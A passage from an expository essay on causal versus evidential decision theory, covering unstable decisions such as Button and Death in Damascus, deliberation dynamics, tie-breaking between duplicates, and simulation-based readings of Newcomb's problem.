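The causal formula includes these impossible outcomes because it depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently. On Robert Stalnaker's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, "if A happened, B would happen" is true when B holds in the nearest possible world in which A happens. Suppose both duplicates are going to push. In a deterministic universe, their pushing follows from the past and the laws of nature, so the nearest world in which one of them holds back must differ from the actual world in its past or its laws.

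If we imagine a different past that leads her to hold back but still leaves the two as duplicates, the other would hold back as well. Schwarz instead keeps the past the same and imagines a small miracle, a tiny breach of the laws of nature, in the agent's brain that makes her choose differently. There is no reason to suppose that a second miracle would occur in the duplicate's brain, so the duplicate pushes as before and they get 100 euros each. Similarly, the cosmic ray disturbed only one of the robots when it sent that robot down the wrong corridor.

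It does seem true that the agent would have got 100 euros if she had held back. But if she acts on this thought and holds back, no miracle occurs. The past and the laws had already determined that she and her duplicate would both hold back. She has only discovered that she was wrong about the actual world, rather than moved to the nearby world she imagined, because in the actual world the duplicate was never going to push.

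Schwarz wondered whether the agent should consider only worlds that she believes possible. Since she is certain that the two choices match, in the nearest such world where she holds back, the duplicate does too. She would then compare 10 euros with a loss of 1,000, and push. But the same restriction would make her cooperate with an exact twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and take only one box when Newcomb's predictor is infallible. Few causal decision theorists would accept that. Schwarz thought it clearer that an agent should choose the better of the two matching outcomes with a duplicate than that she should take one box from an infallible predictor, so he had reason to want a repair that dealt only with duplicates.

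William Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that being certain an outcome won't occur is no reason to leave it out. He gives an example in which two players choose without affecting each other. These are the first player's payoffs:

| | Other picks B1 | Other picks B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pick A2 | 10 | 2 |

The first player is sure that the other will pick B1 if she picks A1, and B2 if she picks A2, because those are the other's best replies. She therefore expects 3 from A1 and 2 from A2, and evidential decision theory recommends A1. Harper thinks this is the wrong answer, because A2 gives her more whichever option the other player picks. She could ignore the remaining two outcomes only if the objective chance of the other's choice depended on hers, and the rules of the game exclude that.

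People who would take one box in Newcomb's problem will not find this persuasive, since the example has the same structure. Even if Harper is right about it, his game is easier for causal decision theory than Button is. When the impossible outcomes are included in his game, A2 is better whatever the player believes, so the advice never changes. In Button, including those outcomes makes the advice flip.

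Determinism makes the duplicates' choices match exactly, but causal decision theory's advice can flip even without an exact match. Suppose the other person is only similar to the agent, and makes the same choice 95 percent of the time whichever act she chooses. Once she decides to push, p, the probability that the other person pushes, is 0.95 and not pushing looks better, but if she then decides not to push, p drops to 0.05 and pushing looks better. This case can be described without a miracle, which matters because philosophers disagree about how causal decision theory should handle determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed argued in 2013 that the theory goes wrong in deterministic universes, and some later writers have amended it while others have defended it as it stands.

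### Unequal acts in an unstable decision

Button is an unstable decision, meaning that becoming confident you will choose any one option makes another look better. A decision can be unstable without involving a duplicate. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, describes a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals has orders to burn it, and she can stop only one of them. She knows from history books that the library burned, so whichever general she stops, the other must have had the orders.

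Gallow finds it troubling when a theory permits an act but withdraws the permission as soon as the agent acts on it. He thinks such a permission was never genuine. This seems to matter little in the library case, though, because the library burns either way and the traveller has no reason to favour one general over the other. One might simply say that both acts are equally rational, or equally irrational.

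This answer is harder to accept when the acts differ in value. Harper discusses a version of *Death in Damascus* in which meeting Death counts as −100, escaping counts as 0, and staying in Damascus adds 5 because the man can visit his mother. If Death's predictions are almost certainly right, evidential decision theory recommends staying, since the man will almost certainly die in either city and can at least see his mother in Damascus. Under causal decision theory, he still can't settle on staying. Once he decides to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so going to Aleppo looks better by 95 points.

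According to Harper, Richter thought that evidential decision theory was clearly superior in this case, and offered the Button payoffs to emphasize this. These payoffs raise the gap between the two acts from 5 points to 1,010 euros. A duplicate is certain to gain 10 euros by pushing and to lose 1,000 by not pushing. The claim that neither choice is more rational than the other is hard to believe, and Schwarz rejects it.

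### A partner who is only known to be rational

So far, Button seems to favour evidential decision theory. Schwarz describes a variant, Ideal Partner, that is a problem for both theories. The buttons and payoffs are the same, but the other person, X, might not be a copy of the agent. All the agent knows about X is that X is ideally rational. She is also certain that she herself is ideally rational.

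Suppose not pushing is rationally acceptable. Then, for all the agent knows, X might not push. But if there is even a slight risk that X won't push, the agent would be irrational not to push, because she could lose 1,000 euros. The assumption that not pushing is acceptable therefore contradicts itself, so not pushing must be irrational.

Pushing becomes the better act only if the chance that X won't push exceeds 9/119, or about 7.6 percent, so a risk of 1 percent isn't enough. This threshold depends only on the stakes. If both lost a million euros when neither pushed, a risk of about one in 11,000 would be enough.

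Now suppose that not pushing is irrational. X always does what is rational, so the agent can be certain that X will push. The agent therefore gets 10 euros if she pushes and 100 if she doesn't, so the irrational act is guaranteed to pay more than the rational one.

Evidential decision theory avoided this difficulty with duplicates because the agent's not pushing was conclusive evidence that her duplicate wouldn't push either. Here she is already certain that X will push. As long as she gives some probability to not pushing, learning that she hasn't pushed can't lower a probability of 1. The evidential formula therefore gives 100 for not pushing and 10 for pushing, as the causal formula does.

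Richter was willing to accept such a conclusion. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Rational Choice and Expected Utility* (1985), he writes that, in a clear sense, rationality need not require the option that an agent can determine to have the highest payoff, and that people go wrong in Newcomb's problem because they overlook this. On his view, one could grant that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, and still deny that it is rational.

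Schwarz saw this more as a reason to reject the assumption that pushing is the only rational act. He calls a decision practically rational if it maximises expected payoff given the agent's beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. By this definition, an irrational act can't have the highest expected payoff. He also rejects a step in the argument that not pushing is irrational. Even if X could rationally hold back, the agent could be certain that X will push without violating practical rationality. Her belief may be unreasonable, but if she holds it, not pushing maximises her expected payoff.

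This also lets him explain why not pushing seems crazy. Someone who doesn't push either fails to maximise expected payoff or is far too confident that the other will push. This confidence is especially strange when the other is her duplicate, because she is considering not pushing and knows that the duplicate will do whatever she does.

Schwarz's solution separates the choice from the beliefs behind it, but it also makes the description of X much less informative. Even if the agent knows that X maximises expected payoff, she can't tell what X will do unless she also knows what X believes. Schwarz tried to fill this gap by requiring an ideally rational person to have reasonable beliefs as well, but this led to a contradiction.

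Let z be the probability that a person with reasonable beliefs assigns to another such person pushing. Each knows that the other uses the same z. If z is below 110/119 (about 0.924), each can work out that the other will push, so z should be 1. If z is above 110/119, each can work out that the other won't push, so z should be 0. That leaves only z = 110/119, where both acts have the same expected payoff and there is no reason to prefer either. But it is hard to see why anyone should be 92.4 percent sure that someone with no reason to prefer pushing will push.

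A reflective oracle could break the tie at random with the right probability, but people with reasonable beliefs have nothing comparable to make them push 110 times in 119.

### Can she know that she will push?

Richter replied in the post's comments. He agreed that someone with strange beliefs might not push, but asked why the agent couldn't be justifiably confident that she and her duplicate would both push. Suppose they have played the game a thousand times and both have pushed every time. When she feels the urge to collect her 10 euros, she can be confident that her duplicate feels it too.

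After such a record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of a repeat, gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the duplicate will push in the next round. Under the causal formula, pushing then has an expected value of about 10 euros and not pushing about 99. If the agent follows the formula and doesn't push, her duplicate does the same, and each loses as much as she earned in the last hundred rounds.

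Richter concluded that someone who decides to push, and knows that she will, has given up causal decision theory as her definition of rational choice. If an agent can be confident and reflective about what she will do, and it would be crazy not to push, then we must reject simple causal decision theory.

Schwarz accepted the reasoning but used it to argue that anyone who wants to keep simple causal decision theory must deny that a rational agent can be both confident and reflective about her own act in this case. He thought this peculiar but not so bad. The more confident she is that she will push, the more confident she is that she would do better by not pushing. If she is certain that another act would be better, she should surely feel some inclination towards it. Her confidence in pushing would then weaken until it reached the balancing credence.

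The thousand rounds make this harder to accept, since they seem to be excellent evidence that she will push again. A causal decision theorist could appeal to James Joyce's principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand. On this view, the agent can set aside her own record while she decides. But the thousand rounds are also her duplicate's record, and she can't ignore that evidence on the same grounds, because she isn't deciding what the duplicate does. Since she is certain that the two choices match, she can't be 99.9 percent sure of the duplicate's choice and less sure of her own.

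Isaac Levi held a stronger view, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent has no probabilities for her own acts while she is deliberating. This would remove the feedback between her choice and her beliefs. But if she is certain that her duplicate's choice will match hers and has no probability for her own pushing, she has none for her duplicate's either. Without a value for p, the causal formula yields no recommendation.

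Schwarz saw a further problem with his own answer. An agent who reflects right up to the moment of choice stays at the balancing credence, where causal decision theory is indifferent between pushing and not pushing. But she must do one or the other, and with an exact duplicate, she gains 10 euros if she pushes and loses 1,000 if she doesn't. Schwarz admitted that there was "certainly something bad about this". The only replies he could think of were to let the agent randomise or to limit decision theory to what she should believe about her act rather than what she should do, and both seemed to him to change the subject.

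## Can the agent settle into a balanced uncertainty, or toss a coin?

Several defenders of causal decision theory think that an agent facing an unstable decision should settle at the balancing credence, as Schwarz's agent did in Button. Alternatively, she could decide by tossing a coin.

### Deliberating in small steps

Brian Skyrms developed the method behind the first proposal in a 1982 paper and a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. As Armendt describes it in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), the agent treats each change in her own leaning as new evidence, uses it to reassess her options, and may then lean differently.

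For the two robots, a round of deliberation goes like this:

1. The robot starts with a probability p that it will take corridor A. Since the other robot is a copy, p is also its probability that the other will take A.
2. It calculates the causal value of each corridor, 2 − p for A and 2p for B.
3. It averages these two values, weighting them by p and 1 − p. Skyrms calls the result the value of the status quo.
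4. It raises the probability of whichever corridor beats the status quo, lowers the other to match, and begins again.

Skyrms allows many rules for how far to move in step 4. He requires only that the rule "seek the good", which means that it raises the probability only of acts that beat the status quo, and raises their combined probability. A common rule, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives for continuous time, looks like this in separate steps:

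new p = (k · p + c(A)) / (k + c(A) + c(B))

Here c(A) is the amount by which A beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't, and c(B) is the same for B. The constant k makes the robot cautious: the larger it is, the smaller the steps. With k = 1 and a start at one half, deliberation runs as follows:

| Round | p | Value of A | Value of B | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
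| 1 | 0.600 | 1.400 | 1.200 | 1.320 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 1.370 | 1.259 | 1.329 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 1.356 | 1.289 | 1.332 |
| 4 | 0.653 | 1.347 | 1.305 | 1.333 |

The probability rises gradually to the balancing credence of 2/3, where both corridors are worth 4/3 and the robot has no reason to change the probability further. A robot that starts at 0.9 first drops past 2/3 to 0.55, then rises back to 2/3.

Whether the robot settles depends on the size of its steps. At k = 0.1 it ends up swinging between about 0.11 and 0.94, and at k = 0 it goes straight to certainty each time, as the layered robots did. Armendt notes that continuous deliberation in *Death in Damascus* always converges, while deliberation in separate steps may oscillate unless the agent's adjustments shrink over time. The payoffs give the robot no reason to prefer small steps, so whether it converges depends partly on how cautious someone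 has made it.

### A state of mind or an act

Richard Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if the agent, supposing that she has decided on it, would not prefer another. Harper pointed out that in *Death in Damascus* neither city is ratifiable, but an even mixture of the two is, provided that Death can't predict how the mixture comes out. For the robots, only the balanced mixture, which takes A two thirds of the time, is ratifiable.

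Philosophers who accept the balance disagree about what the agent ought to have or do. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) begins with a maxim from an Édith Piaf song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Its example, adapted from Andy Egan, is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing seems worth 8.9. But he also thinks that anyone who presses is 90 percent likely to be a psychopath, and that nobody who refrains is one. So once he has decided to press, he expects pressing to be worth −89, and he regrets the decision before carrying it out.

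Arntzenius has Johnny adjust his beliefs gradually until the two acts have equal expected utility, which happens when he is about 10.1 percent sure that he will press. (The paper gives 10/110, but the correct figure for its payoffs is 10/99.) Arntzenius tentatively holds that making a mixed decision is just ending deliberation with such credences. On this view, decision theory is a standard for whether Johnny's beliefs about his acts are rational, not for whether pressing is. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, but he prefers it to the view that a mixed decision means setting a chance device to press with a certain probability. People rarely have such a device, and anyone who had one would face a different problem with infinitely many options.

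James Joyce does recommend acts. According to Armendt, Joyce's papers of 2012 and 2018 start from the requirement that an agent use all the free information available before she decides. An unstable deliberation keeps producing such information until it reaches the balance, so she should judge her options there. Any act she has not ruled out by then is permissible, and she can choose between the remaining acts with an arbitrary tie-breaker. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on miscalculated expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

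Years after the Button posts, Schwarz proposed in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that causal decision theory recommends a state of decision or indecision. In an ordinary problem, that state is a firm decision, so one can say that the theory recommends the act. In an unstable problem, it is a particular degree of indecision, and Schwarz suggests that some chancy process in the agent's head, which doesn't respond to reasons, then selects the act. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues instead that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are her intentions.

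Armendt thinks that none of this deliberation is compulsory. At each moment, causal decision theory endorses whichever act looks best given the agent's current beliefs. If she runs out of time halfway through deliberating, she should do what looks best then. If she sees that further deliberation would only lead to a tie, she can skip it and just pick an option.

Picking arbitrarily is reasonable when an agent's tie-breaker affects only her own act. It is riskier between duplicates, because in Button an arbitrary pick could cost each of them 1,000 euros. An agent there might do better to stop deliberating early, since at even odds the causal formula still favours pushing by a wide margin.

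### How to be nearly sure of an act without preferring it

Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), asks how Johnny could be 90 percent confident of refraining when he sees no reason to prefer either act. Such confidence might be reasonable for someone predicting another person's behaviour, but when Johnny is predicting his own, it looks as if he has given up his agency.

Schwarz answers with Buridan's ass, the donkey between two equally attractive piles of hay. The donkey can resolve to eat from the left pile and be confident that it will, while still finding the piles equally good. But its case is easier than Johnny's, because its resolution doesn't make the other pile more attractive. If Johnny resolves to refrain, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing then looks better by 10 units, so he can't get his 90 percent by resolving.

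Schwarz's other answer, which fits the case better, is to concede that an agent in an unstable decision may have reduced agency. She has full control over her state of indecision but only probabilistic control over what her body does next. This is coherent, but it means that in Button her reasons determine only the odds, and something else determines whether she loses 1,000 euros.

Ahmed also argues that causal decision theory can't avoid recommending that Johnny press. Schwarz gives the payoffs as −90 for a psychopath who presses button A and 10 for anyone else who presses it. Ahmed's argument adds a button B, which kills psychopaths just as well but leaves the agent 1 unit worse off than A would. Pressing B is no sign of being a psychopath, so everyone agrees that it is better than doing nothing. If the choice is between A and B, pressing A is better by 1 unit whether or not the agent is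 a psychopath. Ahmed concludes that pressing A must be better than doing nothing.

The value of pressing A depends on what the agent expects to do, which depends on her alternatives, but the argument treats that value as fixed. When her only options are A and B, she expects to press A, concludes that she is a psychopath, and values pressing A at −90. When she can do nothing instead, she settles at a 10 percent chance of pressing, and pressing A is worth 0. Schwarz's reply therefore blocks the argument. Evidential decision theory needs no such reply, because its values don't depend on what the agent expects to do.

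### Can deliberation reconcile the two theories?

Some evidentialists have hoped to reach the causalists' answers through careful deliberation. Ellery Eells argued that whatever makes Newcomb's predictor accurate must influence the agent through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so P(K | a) equals P(K) and the two formulas give the same result.

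Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, turns this into a model of deliberation. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and y the same given that she takes both. As she deliberates, x and y move towards each other. One box has the higher evidential value only while

1,000,000x > 1,000,000y + 1,000,

that is, while x exceeds y by more than 0.001. When the two probabilities meet, taking both boxes is better, whatever route they took. Huttegger doesn't claim that this always works: deliberation may fail to reveal everything that links an agent's choice to the prediction.

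Khan applied the same model to a version of *Death in Damascus* in which survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let x now be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she flees. Staying has an evidential value of 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so they are equal when x + y = 0.9. If x and y approach each other at equal speed, as Khan finds most plausible, their sum never changes, so the act that starts with the higher value keeps it. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, the sum is 1, which is above 0.9, so the evidentialist stays in Damascus.

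The causal deliberator ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing a little below one half. Khan gives 0.474, though her payoffs and a 99 percent accurate Death yield about 0.449. An evidentialist could reach the same state only if x and y moved at different speeds that made them meet just as her probability of fleeing reached that figure. Khan concludes that the reconciliation looks forced in unstable cases and that this line of argument has so far failed.

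With exact copies, it is hard to see how such deliberation could start. Let x be the probability that the copy takes A if the robot takes A, and y the probability that the copy takes A if the robot takes B. A robot that is sure of a match has x = 1 and y = 0. If x and y both moved to one half, the robot would still choose A on the evidential formula. It would then be certain of its own path but think its copy equally likely to be in either corridor, which a robot that knows it faces a copy can't believe.

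### What the balance earns

So far the balance has only spared the agent from wanting to change her mind. For two copies with separate sources of randomness, it also pays. Suppose each robot takes A with probability p, independently of the other. They both take A with probability p², take different corridors with probability 2p(1 − p), and both take B with probability (1 − p)². Each robot's expected score is

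F(p) = 1 · p² + 2 · 2p(1 − p) + 0 · (1 − p)² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The score there is 4/3, compared with 1 for two robots that always take A. So the balancing credence is also the best shared mixture, the probability the robots would choose if both had to use the same setting.

In Button the corresponding sum is

F(p) = 10p² + 200p(1 − p) − 1,000(1 − p)²,

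which peaks at the familiar 110/119 with about 16.8 euros each. Always pushing earns 10.

It isn't a coincidence that the two probabilities agree. Write a for the payoff when both take A, b when both take B, and d when they differ. Then

F(p) = ap² + 2dp(1 − p) + b(1 − p)²

and its slope is

2[ap + d(1 − p)] − 2[dp + b(1 − p)] = 2[U(A) − U(B)].

A small increase in p makes both robots slightly more likely to take A. The causal formula counts only the effect of the robot's own shift, but the other robot's shift has the same effect on the score, since both use the same probability and always receive the same amount. The formula misses exactly half the benefit but still gives the right direction in which to change p. By following it in small steps, the robots reach the top of the curve.

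The prisoner's dilemma between twins lacks this feature because the twins don't have a common payoff. If each twin cooperates with probability p, each expects 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which rises by 999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1. Each twin's own shift towards cooperation lowers her payoff by 1,000, while her twin's shift raises it by 1,000,000. The causal formula leaves out the effect of her twin's shift, so small steps lead both twins to defect.

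Even when the copies have common payoffs, a balance can be the worst place to stop. In the high-low game, copies who press high with the balancing probability of 1/11 average only 10/11, less than the 1 each would get if both always pressed low. They are unlikely to stay there, because any small change in that probability moves deliberation further towards high or low. Schwarz would count only the best resting point as rational, which here is certainty of pressing high. Rational copies would then press high even if they began by expecting low.

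### When the tie-breaker is copied too

The gains in the robot game and Button require the copies' final choices to be independent. Suppose instead that both robots break the tie with a random number generator that starts from the same seed. They are each 2/3 likely to take A, but they always take the same corridor. Their average score is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, which is worse than always taking A. Duplicates in Button who balance in this way lose 66.4 euros on average:

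(110 × 10 − 9 × 1,000) / 119 ≈ −66.4.

The causal formula does not reflect this, because it uses only the probability that the other pushes. That probability is 110/119 whether or not the tie-breakers match, so the formula values either act at 16.8 euros in both cases. If there is more than about an 8 percent chance that the duplicates share a tie-breaker, balancing at 110/119 earns them less than pushing. In the robot game, where a collision in B brings a much smaller loss, the chance would have to exceed one half.

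The original pair in Button also share whatever brain process picks an act when reasons don't settle the choice, so Schwarz's suggestion about that process gives them no way to reach the 100-euro outcomes.

### Why a causal agent won't pay for a coin

If copies lack independent randomness, perhaps they could buy it. Suppose a device sends the robot into A with probability q and into B otherwise, and using it has no effect on the other robot. With the robot's beliefs about the other held fixed, and the device's result telling it nothing about the other's path, the value of using it is

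U(device) = q · U(A) + (1 − q) · U(B).

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it can't be greater than the larger one. At the balancing credence the two are equal, and the device is as good as either corridor. If the device has a fee f, it is worth at least f less than the best single act, whatever the robot believes, so a causal agent never pays to use it, however small the fee.

This loses points for two robots that have no randomness of their own. Suppose a merchant offers each of them, for 0.01 points, a die that picks A two times in three. If both accept, they average about 1.32 points after the fee. If both refuse, they end up in the same corridor and get at most 1 point. But a robot that is sure its copy will use the die expects the copy to be in A with probability 2/3, so walking straight into A is worth 4/3 points and using the die is worth 0.01 less. It therefore refuses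 the die to save 0.01 points, and its copy does the same.

### Dicing with Death

Ahmed turned this refusal into an objection in *Dicing with Death* (2014). The man in Damascus again has to avoid Death, but he can now pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city. Death can predict whether he will use the coin, but not how it will land. In Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, survival is worth 10. If the man chooses a city himself, he will almost certainly die. If he uses the coin, he survives half the time, for an average of 5 minus the fee, so it seems obvious that he should pay.

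Causal decision theory never tells the agent to toss the coin. If m is his probability that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo is worth 10m and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − m). These values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while tossing the coin is worth less than 5.

Schwarz replied in a post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. A causal agent who deliberates properly ends up undecided between the cities, and something then breaks the tie. Ahmed assumes that Death can predict this tie-breaker but not the coin. Schwarz works out the average results for the other combinations too, with f for the fee:

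| What Death can predict | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in two of the four cases and worse only in Ahmed's. That weakens the claim that the coin is always the sensible choice, but it doesn't help an agent who is in Ahmed's case. It also doesn't help an agent predicted by an exact copy, because the copy breaks the tie the same way she does.

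Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends indecision in Ahmed's case. If the man knows that Death has foreseen his tie-breaker, he knows that staying undecided means death. Going to Aleppo, staying put and tossing the coin all look better than staying undecided, so indecision isn't stable. No other option is stable either. For example, if he is certain that he will toss the coin, he has no idea where Death is, and can save the fee by going straight to Aleppo.

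To make this conclusion easier to accept, Schwarz supposes that using the coin means losing both arms. A man who expects to use it should notice that he would have an even chance of survival if he walked to Aleppo with his arms intact. Perhaps we favour the coin only because we assume that one of the options must be rational, and going to either city clearly isn't.

Schwarz leaves open whether decision theory should make no recommendation in such cases or have an extra rule for them. He considers a rule that ranks states of mind by how well the agent could expect to do in each, and it ranks deciding to toss the coin first. The same rule would help the copies. If the robots know that their tie-breakers match, the balance is worth only 2/3 to them, and no state is stable. The best of the unstable states is a firm decision to take A, worth 1, or to use the merchant's die if he is there. In Button,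 the best state is a firm decision to push. Evidential decision theory gives the same answers, but a causalist could apply the rule only to problems with no stable state and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Lu, whose paper was an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, doubts that Ahmed's case makes sense. Death might predict the man's choice by simulating his reasoning. But the reasoning ends in a tie, and since the man himself can't tell what he will do next, Lu argues that Death couldn't tell either, even from a perfect simulation of his deliberation. This is right if the simulation stops where the reasoning stops. If it also includes the process that breaks the tie, Death can predict the choice even though the man can't. Similarly, a program may have no way to predict the next output of its random number generator, but a second run from the same seed will produce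 the same output.

Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. In the first, the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of shots by reading the kicker's movements, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. She should use it. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, but somehow still saves 99 percent. Lu thinks that the gadget would then only scar her, and that people who want to toss the coin are confusing Death with the first goalkeeper. The comparison explains the causalist's view well, but someone who would take one box from Newcomb's predictor will want the gadget in both cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes Ahmed's example as evidence that the causalist's dependency hypotheses leave something out.

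### Paying to be told apart

The robots refuse the die, but whether they would give up points for another way of telling themselves apart depends on their credences. A robot that is certain its copy will take A would not, because it already expects 2 points from taking B and no information could improve its prospects. A robot at the balancing credence expects only 4/3 points. If it could learn which way the other was going before it chose, it would always get 2, so the information would be worth up to 2/3 of a point.

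Exact copies can't simply watch each other, because both would wait. Suppose instead that each robot has a serial number, 1 or 2, under a panel and can pay a fee c to read it. A robot that reads 1 takes A, one that reads 2 takes B, and one that doesn't look takes A with probability 2/3.

Whether looking is worth the fee depends on whether the copy looks. If the copy doesn't look, the number is no guide to where it will go, so the robot gains nothing by looking. If the copy does look, a robot that also looks gets 2 points minus the fee. A robot that doesn't look thinks the copy is equally likely to be in either corridor, and can expect at most 1.5 points, by taking A. In general, if the copy looks with probability r, looking is worth r/2 points more than not looking, before the fee.

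A causal robot therefore pays whenever r is greater than 2c. With a fee of 0.1, it pays if it is more than 20 percent confident that its copy will look. Since r is also its probability that it will look itself, deliberation that starts above 20 percent leads both robots to open their panels, and they pass each other with 1.9 points each. Deliberation that starts below 20 percent leads both to keep the fee and do without the number.

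## What changes if the agent might itself be the simulation?

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes a forecast by running a copy of the agent, and the copy can't tell that it is a copy, then the agent can't be sure that it isn't the copy. This matters for causal decision theory because the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box, so the copy's choice causes the forecast.

Scott Aaronson made this argument in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had reached it independently, and recalls that the journal *Mind* rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier. Both begin by asking how anyone could predict so well. Aaronson imagines someone facing the boxes whose mind wanders to a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar. She counts the letters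 in their names, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor who foresees this choice must also foresee the memories behind it. Aaronson concludes that reliably predicting this choice is as hard as predicting anything else about her, and that any predictor that can do it is detailed enough to count as another copy of her.

### Newcomb's problem from two positions

Let c be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box leads the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and the real agent collects it whether she takes one box or both. If she is the real agent, the contents are already settled and taking one box costs her $1,000. So

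U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1,000,000c − 1,000(1 − c).

If c is one half, the expected value of taking one box is $499,500 higher than that of taking both. Taking one box is better whenever c is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The causal formula hasn't changed. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post that makes the same argument, lists the events in order. The predictor scans the agent and runs the copy, the copy chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the real agent chooses. Only the copy's choice affects what is in the box. One commenter objected that this was backward causation under another name. Another replied that people are often unsure of their place in the world. Someone might know that she is descended from a famous person without knowing whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild, and causal decision theory can handle that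 uncertainty.

Neal also uses the argument to answer Nozick's observation that a friend who could see into both boxes would certainly advise the agent to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, if the predictor has simulated the agent without him, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one box. This reply works only if the friend is as unsure as the agent about whether he is in a simulation. A friend who knew that he was outside any simulation would still recommend both boxes, and the agent would learn from his advice that she was real.

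### What the simulated agent has to want

A simulated agent can't spend the million, so the argument works only if she cares about someone who can. Neal supposes that she has sympathy for her real counterpart, or that she meant to give the money to charity all along. Aaronson assumes that her goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. "Simulation-aware causal decision theory" admits that the theory may fail without this goal, but says that anyone designing such an agent would want to build it in.

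In Newcomb's problem, taking one box can be better even if the agent cares only slightly about her counterpart. Suppose that c, her credence that she is the simulation, is one half, that she values her counterpart's money at a fraction w of her own, and that the $1,000 in a simulated box is as good to her as real money while the simulation lasts. Taking one box then costs her $1,000 in either position and gains her the equivalent of $1,000,000w if she is the simulation, so it is better when w is above 0.002. If the opaque box could hold only $3,000, w would have to be above two thirds.

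The agent must also be unable to tell whether she is the real agent or the copy. If simulated boxes flickered slightly, the copy would see the flicker and take one box, while the real agent would see no flicker, take both, and leave with $1,001,000. The prediction would be wrong, so a predictor who relies on simulation and is nearly always right must make the simulation hard to tell from reality. Neal also assumes that a good enough simulation of a person is conscious. The argument may not need this assumption for a programmed agent, since all that matters is that the same procedure runs in both places.

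A commenter under Aaronson's post doubted that prediction requires a copy, since the predictor needs to know only which box the person will pick. If Aaronson's solution became famous, he added, the predictor could just check whether the person had heard of it and accepted it. Neal thinks that anyone who wants the paradox taken seriously should suggest how the predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. He adds that a less accurate predictor might still run a perfect simulation, with a careless assistant introducing errors afterwards. But a predictor who relies on a track record and is right 60 percent of the time runs no copy. Then c is zero and a causal agent takes both boxes, although the evidential formula still favours taking one.

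### Halfers and thirders

The agent's credence that it is the simulation is harder to settle when the predictor only sometimes runs a copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who tosses a coin and is 75 percent accurate. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she runs a copy and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and someone who takes both boxes finds it with probability 0.25.

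The agent could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Her belief about which of these she is is a self-locating belief, and philosophers disagree about how to form one. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Halfers say Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

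| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Advantage of one box | $249,250 | $332,667 |

The halfer and the thirder both take one box here because the prize is so large. If the transparent box holds t dollars instead of $1,000, the halfer takes one box when 1,000,000/4 is greater than 3t/4, so t must be below $333,333. The thirder takes one box when 1,000,000/3 is greater than 2t/3, so t must be below $500,000.

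The thirder's threshold is also right for someone choosing a rule before the problem begins. One-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers average $250,000 + t, where t is the amount in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better when t is below $500,000. If t is $400,000, a causal halfer takes both boxes and averages $650,000, which is $100,000 less than she would average by one-boxing.

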